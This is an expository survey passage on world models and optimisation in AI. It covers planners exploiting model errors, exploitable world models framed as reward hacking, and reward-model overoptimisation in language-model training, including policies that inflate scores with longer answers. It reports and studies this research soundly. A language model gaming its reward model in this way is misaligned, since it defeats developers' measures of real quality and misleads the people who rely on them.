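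Differentiable planning puts the planner inside the network that training adjusts. If a plan turns out badly, training changes the world model in whatever way would have led to a better plan, whether or not the model's predictions become more accurate. Wei and colleagues call this the most direct solution. It requires calculating how each change to the model would alter the plan, and that calculation is complicated and often only approximate.

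Control as inference treats model learning and decision-making as one problem in probability. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, use it to train the model and the policy on the same objective. The policy acts inside the learned model and collects a modified reward:

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r(s, a) + log[ p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a) ] − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

Here p is the real probability of a transition and q is the model's. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.8, the middle term subtracts about 2.08, so the policy gains less from transitions whose probability the model overestimates. A second network estimates the ratio p/q by learning to tell real transitions from the model's. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the expected discounted sum of these modified rewards never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected return. A high score in the model therefore guarantees a good result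 outside it, provided that the second network is as accurate as possible.

But the best model for this objective is optimistic by design wherever chance affects the outcome. It multiplies the probability of each course of events by its return, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two outcomes are equally likely and have returns of 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so it predicts an average return of 2.5 instead of 2. The modified reward corrects for this during training, and the optimism can help a system explore. Wei and colleagues report that in one case the model made goals look closer than they were, so using it later to estimate distances would give wrong answers.

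A model fitted to one task may fail on the next. Suppose a new task depends on two success rates that world model B predicts wrongly, and the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4. If B predicts 0.3 and 0.7, the planner makes the wrong choice. If B predicts 0.9 and 0.7, overstating both by 0.3, the planner chooses correctly, but only by luck. World model A, which failed the first task, predicts both rates exactly.

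Most of the papers in the survey study one task at a time, so there is little evidence of how large this drawback is in practice. Training on many tasks might reduce it. Wei and colleagues describe a system pretrained on 80 control tasks. After some further training, it performed almost twice as well on new tasks as a system trained from scratch. Its developers didn't check whether its model had become more accurate, and another group found that its models trained on many tasks were useful but still wrong.

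Training a model purely for accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will work when the task changes. Lambert and colleagues trained models on cartpole data collected with the cart's target at the centre of the track, then moved the target. The models worked for nearby targets but did worse further out, where they had little data.

### Choosing a model without trying it

A developer could keep the likelihood objective, save many versions of the model during training, and use whichever one plans best. This would take little work if a test on recorded data could identify the best version. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, looked for such a test in LunarLander, a simulation of landing a craft gently on a pad. They trained a world model on 180,916 steps of human piloting and saved 100 versions. A planner then flew 20 landings with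 each version, using model-predictive control with a 25-step horizon.

In the main run, the average return, smoothed over neighbouring versions, peaked at 153 after 310 passes through the data and collapsed after 380. The model's error on recordings kept out of training continued to fall throughout, so choosing the version with the lowest error would have meant picking one from after the collapse.

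In one set of eight runs that differed only in their random seed, five collapsed. With the same data and settings, one seed ended with an average return of −32 on one type of graphics chip and 158 on another. Among a handful of runs compared directly, the one with the worst prediction error late in training had by far the best return, 189.

Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed in the first two versions of their paper that a statistic computed from the model could predict performance and be used to pick a good version of the model. They withdrew the claim after testing more runs. They then screened 108 statistics, and none predicted collapse better than chance could explain. The most promising had an absolute correlation of 0.82 with performance in the original runs, but no more than 0.17 in twelve new ones.

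Tests on recorded data may be unable to detect a collapse, because they score the model on situations that human pilots reached, while a collapse develops over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions. The models also predicted rare events poorly. A crash loses 100 points, but 25 steps ahead the models predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. These predictions were equally poor in runs that didn't collapse, so they alone can't explain the collapses.

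The world model was still valuable. A policy trained entirely inside one version of it from the main run averaged 189.5 over 100 new landings. A model-free policy trained on 65 times as many real steps averaged 183.7, a difference well within chance. The researchers used test landings to find the good part of the run and choose the versions, and the comparison of real steps leaves those landings out.

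The same kind of model never collapsed on Reacher, a simulated arm, with the same eight seeds, so the problem may depend heavily on the task. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend setting aside a small number of trials, run with the planner in control, to choose among saved models.

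## How an optimiser exploits the errors in its model

Planners tend to choose actions that their world models overrate, even when a model is right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and usually both contribute. The more options a planner compares, the larger the biggest overestimate among them is likely to be.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option a decision-maker chooses will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options, each worth exactly zero and estimated with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move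 further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some faulty simulation results, but this finding still held.

### Searching harder or estimating better

Suppose the true values of the options are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model's estimates add independent normal errors with standard deviation s. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1+s²), so the best of N estimates averages m(N)√(1+s²). Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. On average only 1/(1+s²) of a high estimate reflects real value and the rest is error. Multiplying the two gives

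expected true value of the chosen option = m(N) / √(1+s²)

| Error s | Options N | Average estimate of the chosen option | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 12.18 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 |

With s = 3, the option that looks best out of 100 has an estimated value of 7.93 but a true value of 0.79. Comparing 10,000 options instead raises the true value to 1.22, while cutting the error to s = 1 raises it to 1.77. If the error is already s = 1, comparing 10,000 options gives a true value of 2.72, while halving the error gives only 2.24. Even perfect estimates of the original 100 options would give no more than 2.51. Whether more search or a more accurate model helps more therefore depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options.

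Halving a random error takes four independent measurements of each option, or 400 in all. At s = 1, measuring 400 options once each would instead give 2.10, which is less than the extra accuracy gives. At s = 0.5, the larger search does better, by 2.65 to 2.43.

A planner can't average out a trained network's errors by running it again on the same input, because the network makes the same error each time. Developers can instead train several networks, called an ensemble, and average their predictions. With s = 3, averaging ten networks with independent errors would raise the true value of the option picked from 100 from 0.79 to 1.82. If the networks share half of their error variance, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the true value rises only to 1.03, and adding more networks can't raise it above 1.07.

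The formula assumes that the model is equally unreliable about every option. When it isn't, a planner should discount the less reliable estimates more heavily. An estimate of 4 with s = 3 implies an expected true value of 4/10, or 0.4. An estimate of 1.5 with s = 0.5 implies 1.5/1.25, or 1.2, so the option with the lower estimate is the better choice.

Pessimistic methods go further and penalise uncertainty itself. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, describes one called MOReL, which treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends. This keeps the planner away from places where the model may be badly wrong, but also from unfamiliar options that might be good. Other methods, such as R-Max, send the system towards uncertain places so that it can learn about them, which makes sense when mistakes do little harm.

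With normally distributed errors, a larger search always helps at least a little. It may not help when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a model is exactly right about 99 options in 100 and overrates the rest by random amounts far larger than any real difference. If a search includes any overrated options, the planner will pick one of them, and its true value will be zero on average. The best-looking option is worth 1.39 on average in a search of 10, 0.92 in a search of 100, and almost nothing in a search of 1,000.

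Improving the model's typical accuracy can't help in this example, because its typical error is already zero. The developer has to find the rare large errors or stop the search early. The average true value peaks at about 1.5, when the search covers 20 to 30 options. A larger search could still be worthwhile if very large true values were common as well.

### When a world model reverses a preference

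In planning, the options are policies, and the errors lie in the model's predictions of where each policy leads. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it reverses the ranking of any two policies π and π′:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

As before, J_real is the real return and J_model is the predicted return. World model A in the earlier example was exploitable because it predicted a higher return for going right when going left was better.

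The paper proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable if the set of policies is broad enough. Its broadest result covers non-stationary policies, which can change with time, such as running the heater for ten minutes and then following the thermometer. If the choice of policy affects the return in the real environment, a model is unexploitable over all such policies only if it ranks every pair as the real environment does or predicts the same return for every policy.

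Restricting the planner to the smaller set of stationary policies, which always treat the same state in the same way, doesn't solve the problem. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At every point, the real return and the predicted return each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If the two directions differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after the step in the wrong order. If the directions agree everywhere, the model ranks all the policies correctly. The argument requires only that the planner can choose some policy and every slight variation on it, so it applies even to a set of policies that are all close to the best.

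The definition is adapted from the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, with world models in place of reward functions. Every case of model exploitation can be converted into a case of reward hacking. The conversion keeps the true transition probabilities and sets the reward for each state and action to how many more times π′ visits it than π does, with later visits discounted. π′ then scores higher than π under this reward, as it did under the faulty model. The reward need not resemble any that a designer would write, so the proof doesn't show that the two problems have the same causes in practice.

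The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a system should press button A, which is worth 1 in every state, but its reward function rewards pressing button B instead. The system will press B. No error in a world model could cause this, because the value of pressing a button doesn't depend on what happens next. Limiting the system to a short list of policies also protects less against faulty world models than against faulty rewards. For almost any finite list, some imperfect reward function preserves every strict preference it expresses, but the paper gives a counterexample to the same claim about world models.

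An exploitable model may be harmless in practice. One reversed pair of policies is enough to make a model exploitable, even if their returns differ by only a thousandth of a point, no planner would choose either policy, or the optimiser never finds the pair. A reversal among policies close to the best does little harm because they all earn nearly the same real return. Conversely, a model that predicts the same return for every policy is unexploitable but useless for planning. The researchers call their own definition restrictive and doubt that small, rare reversals matter for safety.

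They therefore add a tolerance, ε, and count a reversal only if both differences are larger than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that no such reversal exists if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

Here δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, across all states and actions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires errors a hundred times smaller. A simpler, stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives limits of 10 and 100 steps. Beyond the safe horizon, large reversals are possible but not certain.

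This supports the common practice of using short rollouts, in which the planner simulates only a few steps before relying on real observations or a separate estimate of what follows. But a planner with a short horizon gives little weight to distant rewards. With γ = 0.9, it gives a reward 50 steps away only about half a percent of its value. The guarantee is also hard to use because it relies on a tight version of the simulation lemma that uses the worst error anywhere instead of an average, and developers can't measure that error in states missing from their data. These results all assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't directly cover a robot arm that moves continuously.

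### Over-optimising a reward model

For language models, the faulty predictor is often the reward model used in post-training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of searching harder for high-scoring responses.

Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth and used them to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked whether the gold score rose along with the proxy score.

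They tracked the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original. For choosing the best of n samples it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed two formulas:

Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

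α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β is the strength of the over-optimisation that later undoes it. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and is back to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Choosing the best of n samples is the same selection problem as before, so the gold score would have kept rising if the errors had been independent and normal. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have another distribution or something else goes wrong. They mostly blame responses that differ from those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for instance, the model might reward length even in answers that are already too long for people. Larger reward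 models had a smaller β, which fits the idea that they handle unfamiliar responses better.

Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence to keep the policy close to where it started. In these experiments the penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

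Another remedy is to collect new judgements on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue optimising. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds of this adds βd ln k to the final gold score. With β = 0.1 and d = 10, using four rounds instead of one would add about 1.39. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

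The same problem occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold scores.

Gao and colleagues found that more data improved gold scores, but no clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent normal draws. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the expected best of those grows only like √log M. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the original can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain is therefore roughly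 proportional to

√min(log M, K)

so the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Any further drift has no more information behind it and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on data, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact curve. The tests covered best-of-n selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not involve training the policy.

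### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model gives the higher score to the response that people or another trusted judge prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher accuracy on RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

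Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*. In most of it, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. Choosing among 16 responses is fairly mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8, so it leaves little room to exploit rare errors.

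Accuracy was a weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy. Results also dropped sharply when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from the policy. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to use a top-ranked reward model's recipe in their own set-up rather than the model itself.

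*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest trained the best policy on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, but a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better result, and how easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise its scores by giving longer answers, whereas answer lengths were much more stable with the largest.

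Reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. *R-Align* (2026) describes two such models that supervised the same policy in the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims to predict the quality of trained policies much better than other benchmarks do, which suggests that better tests could narrow the gap between benchmark scores and policy quality.

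Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a cause of slow training that is unrelated to exploitation. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly, but the differences are too small to train the policy quickly. Training speed depends on the reward variance, the spread of scores across the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one.

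Their experiments used another reward model's scores as the true reward and put all the reward models on a common scale. One ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111, and the policy trained with it improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate models. The reward model with the highest variance, 0.630, ranked 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The comparison covered only a handful of reward models, including the perfectly accurate one, which was designed to make training slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

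The advantage of high variance can also be temporary. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. When Razin and colleagues trained policies with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it didn't produce the best policy because it was inaccurate. Variance doesn't matter in best-of-n selection, where only the ranking counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. That helps explain why accuracy was a better guide there in Malik and colleagues' tests.

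*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some reward model errors speed up learning for simple policies with a single prompt. In the simplest case, the push that training gives an answer equals its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. For example, a policy might give a bad answer (true reward 0) with probability 0.60, a mediocre one (0.5) with probability 0.39 and an excellent one (1) with probability 0.01. The average reward is then 0.205, so the push is 0.115 towards the mediocre answer and 0.008 towards the excellent one, and training may settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the only positive push is towards the excellent one.

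Shang and colleagues show that giving partial credit can hold back training when the policy is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. They also adjusted ranking accuracy to weight each mistake by how much it would harm training. The adjusted measures usually predicted the quality of the trained language model better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

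## When succeeding at goals requires an accurate world model

A system that pursues a single goal may need almost no world model. In a 2023 online exchange about networks trained to play Othello, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a version of the game with a "win" button that players can press on the first move. The best possible player presses it and learns nothing else about Othello. Branwen argued more generally that training for reward preserves only the knowledge that helps to earn reward. Networks trained until they played perfectly would all be value equivalent, and they could ignore any part of the board that didn't affect their choice of move. Branwen also pointed to chess endgame databases, which list perfect play for positions with few pieces. They play better than any person but don't contain the model of chess that their makers used to compute them.

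Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that developers don't train real systems to perfection. They stop training large language models well before that point because continuing would be a poor use of computing power. Results about the outcome of unlimited training are therefore a poor guide to the networks people build. Turner added that many parameter settings can produce the same perfect policy, some using a world model and others using shortcuts. He thought it more useful to ask which of these settings training tends to produce.

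Branwen conceded much of this. Outside simple problems like Othello, he expected most systems to stop short of perfect play and keep traces of the world models they began with. A large language model controlling a robot would probably keep most of its knowledge because it has spare capacity. A smaller network trained to copy the robot's behaviour with less compute might lose much of that knowledge.

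Neither of them offered measurements, and the button example involves only one goal.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is a well-known early attempt to prove that control requires a model. A regulator keeps a system's outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The theorem covers regulators that keep outcomes as steady as possible and are also as simple as possible. Such a regulator always responds to a given state of the system with the same action, and Conant and Ashby count this matching of actions to states as a model of the system.

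That is a very weak sense of "model", since the matching may even assign the same action to every state. If leaving a heater on all day kept a room equally steady in all weathers, the heater would count as a model of the room even if it had no controls. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects that the definition applies even to systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need one. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he has seen in mathematics.

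Virgo and colleagues point out that the proof also leaves out good regulators that are more complex than they need to be, and that researchers in artificial life have built many agents that seem to manage their tasks without a model. Wentworth offers a repaired theorem, in which the best minimal regulator must reconstruct the system internally if its information has to pass through a narrow enough channel.

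In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a more demanding kind of success: performing well even after the environment changes. They prove that an agent able to cope with enough different changes must have learned a causal model, however its developers built or trained it. A causal model can be used to predict what would happen if someone intervened. For example, if damp air and condensation on a window always appear together, an agent can predict both without knowing which causes the other. But to predict that the air will stay damp after someone wipes the window dry, it needs to know that the condensation doesn't cause the damp air.

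### Goal depth and failure rate

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent observes the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states or take one of a set of actions, whether now, at the next time step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as warming a room to 20 °C, then letting it cool to 18 °C. A composite goal offers a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

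A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes a goal as an input, along with what has happened so far, and returns an action. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy:

P(success with this policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success with the best policy)

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If the best policy would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Despite its name, δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy, not the share of attempts that fail. An agent that achieves a goal once in a hundred attempts has a δ of zero for that goal if no policy could do better.

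Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201, so halving it takes about four times the depth. Even an agent that is far from optimal can have to encode an accurate model, since with δ = 0.9 the bound reaches 0.105 at depth 451. For agents that are close to optimal, the error shrinks faster, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. If P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero, because no agent with δ below 1 can rely entirely on an impossible outcome when it could choose a possible one.

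### How either-or goals reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a room is at 18 °C with the heater on. In the next minute, it warms to 18.2 °C with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays at 18 °C. An observer wants to find this probability from a heating controller's choices alone.

The observer sets a goal that the controller can meet in two ways. Both involve ten trials, each starting with the room at 18 °C and running the heater for a minute. If the controller's first action is to turn the heater on, it succeeds if the room warms in at most k of the ten trials. If it first leaves the heater off, it succeeds if the room warms in more than k. The controller can't influence how often the room warms in these trials, so its best first action is the one whose condition is more likely to be met.

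| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.879 | off |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.678 | off |
| 8 | 0.624 | 0.376 | on |
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.107 | on |

As the observer raises k, a perfect controller changes its first action at k = 8, so the observer estimates 8/10 = 0.8. A controller with δ = 0.1 must make the same choices, because in every row the worse bet's chance is less than 90% of the better one's. With δ = 0.5, the controller could still choose "off" at k = 8, since 0.376 is more than half of 0.624. If it did, it would switch at k = 9 and the observer would estimate 0.9.

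Each trial takes two steps of the goal, one to return to the starting state and act, and one for the outcome. The opening action takes one more step, so a goal of depth 51 allows 25 trials and a goal of depth 201 allows 100. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole world model. For a given transition, the proof needs only one goal for each value of k, so the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals than the definition requires.

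The procedure used by Richens and colleagues recovers the real probabilities, because a competent agent's choices depend on them. Earlier theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, show only that an observer can interpret an agent as having beliefs, and Richens and colleagues note that this might be possible even for an agent that acts at random.

An experiment tested a simplified procedure for recovering transition probabilities from agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent did as badly as possible on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, yet the average error still fell as the agents became able to handle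 deeper goals. For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031. The remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned.

The researchers gave every agent an explicit world model for planning, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that such a model can be recovered from behaviour, but not that a network built without a world model would learn one through training.

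### Why breadth and length both matter

The bound gives no information at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues explain why with a second theorem. If an agent is optimal for every goal it can achieve with its next action, its policy still gives no information about the value of any transition probability. They prove this with an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal for every immediate goal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

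The same thing happens to a lesser degree when actions differ. Suppose an agent must pick the button more likely to open a door. It should pick the left one whether the chances are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, or 0.2 and 0.1. Its choice shows which button is better but not how likely either is to work. The observer could infer a probability from the heating controller's behaviour because they could compare the same event with many different thresholds, which required repeated trials.

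These results fit with Branwen's argument. His Othello player has one goal, which it can achieve in one move. A chess endgame database can play long sequences of moves, but only for the sake of the game's result. It wouldn't help someone who wanted to leave a knight on a particular square, whatever the result. The agent in the second theorem can achieve any goal that takes one step, but not longer ones. Only an agent that is good at enough goals, over long enough sequences, must encode an accurate world model.

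Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is true of what a trained agent's policy must encode, but their theorem doesn't restrict how developers train the agent. Developers could reward a network for reaching many distant goals without training it to predict the next state. If the network became good enough at reaching them, its policy would still encode an accurate world model. This result counts against the view that optimisation and accuracy conflict, at least for agents with many goals. It also supports LeCun's emphasis on world models, because an agent can't become good at all these goals in an environment that is too complicated to learn.

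### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee can be too loose to show that an agent's model includes rare events. Suppose an action causes a crash with probability 0.001. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the bound on the model's error is about 0.0033, more than three times the probability of a crash. The agent's choices could therefore be consistent with a crash being impossible. Reducing the bound to half the true probability would require a depth of nearly 9,000. An agent could do well on the theorem's goals while its model leaves out the accident its developers most want to avoid.

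The assumptions about the environment are also restrictive. A robot can't return a broken plate to its earlier state, so it can't repeat the trials that the proof needs. Transition probabilities may change over time, and a robot's position and speed vary continuously instead of taking a finite number of values. Richens and colleagues suspect that learning to generalise is harder still in more realistic environments, but their proof doesn't cover those environments.

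The theorem also doesn't show how an agent uses the information it encodes. A vast table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although looking up an entry involves no planning. In this sense, a policy contains a world model if someone can calculate the model from the policy's choices. This doesn't establish that a network represents the model internally and consults it when choosing an action. The procedure can also underestimate an agent that has an accurate model but plans badly, because its choices may not reflect what it has learned.

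### Agents that act at random or see only part of the state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that make some choices at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that chooses its first action by coin toss has an even chance of picking the better bet, so it achieves at least half the best success rate without knowing anything about the probability. When δ is below one half, the agent must favour the better bet whenever the difference is large enough. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 trials, the bound is 0.079 instead of 0.053.

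Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as ten successes in a row or two failures in a row. If an agent prefers ten successes to two failures, but prefers one failure to ten successes, and always picks the likelier option, then

P¹⁰ ≥ (1 − P)² and P¹⁰ ≤ 1 − P

which puts P between about 0.755 and 0.835. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

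The extension to partial observability is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The either-or goals set no time limit, so an agent can carry out the trials by acting at random until it reaches the right state and takes the right action. It needs knowledge only for its first action, which decides the bet. Cifuentes describes the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent may achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a robot that must reach a visible target quickly.

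*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to that case by considering bets on whether a given observation will follow a given course of action. It assumes that the agent loses little on average compared with the best choices. The agent's memory must then distinguish between past experiences that call for different predictions. If it merges two of them, the agent will bet the same way after both and lose on at least one. Bets on the same prediction at several thresholds can reveal the probability itself, much as the heating controller's choices did. Requiring good average performance is also more realistic than limiting failure on every goal.

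### Agents that are competent only in places

An agent may be unable to stay within the same limit for every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent's actions depend only on the present state and the goal, and the agent isn't optimal, no δ below 1 holds for it at every depth. Small shortfalls can accumulate. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best success rate on each of 100 independent steps achieves only 37% of the best rate on the whole sequence. In theory, fixing δ and increasing n makes the recovered model as accurate as anyone likes, but these non-optimal agents can't keep δ fixed as n grows.

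Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They give the agent goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition's probability, and check whether the agent's choices fit the true value. For each transition that passes, they prove an error bound for δ below 0.5:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

Here n corresponds to the number of trials in their algorithm. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and 100 trials, the bound is 0.008, compared with 0.050 from the bound of Richens and colleagues. With δ = 0.1, the figures are 0.037 and 0.053. But the second term doesn't shrink with more trials, so at δ = 0.1 the older bound becomes tighter after about 240 trials.

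The check needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or recorded data. A developer can use it to find which parts of a known environment the agent has learned, but not to discover how an unknown environment works. Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour can be misleading for transitions that do not pass the check. If an agent fails at a set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

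In their experiments, estimates for transitions that passed the check became more accurate as depth increased, while the error for the others stayed high. This is partly because the check removes estimates that disagree with the true value. A test in a maze of 625 states gives more independent evidence. The researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and the agent consistently collected the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The agent planned its routes with an explicit world model, so the test shows how errors in such a model affect behaviour, but not what a network trained only for reward would learn.

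## How accurate the world models inside trained networks are

Researchers examine a particular network's internal workings or test its behaviour to find out what it has learned, which a theorem about capable agents can't show.

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. In probing, researchers train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some fact about the world from those numbers. If a probe can predict from a heating controller's activations whether a window is open, the activations contain that information, although the controller may never use it. In intervention, researchers test whether the controller uses the information by altering the activations until the probe's output changes from "open" to "closed", then checking whether the controller turns the heater down. Behavioural tests instead put the network in unusual situations, such as a room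 with a much weaker heater, where responses learned in training may fail but an accurate world model should still help.

Probes usually look for the present state of the world, so they test a network's internal representation and not its predictions.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known example of probing and intervention is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs elsewhere on the board. Othello-GPT learns to predict the next move from a list of the previous moves, each named by its square. It is never given the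 board or the rules.

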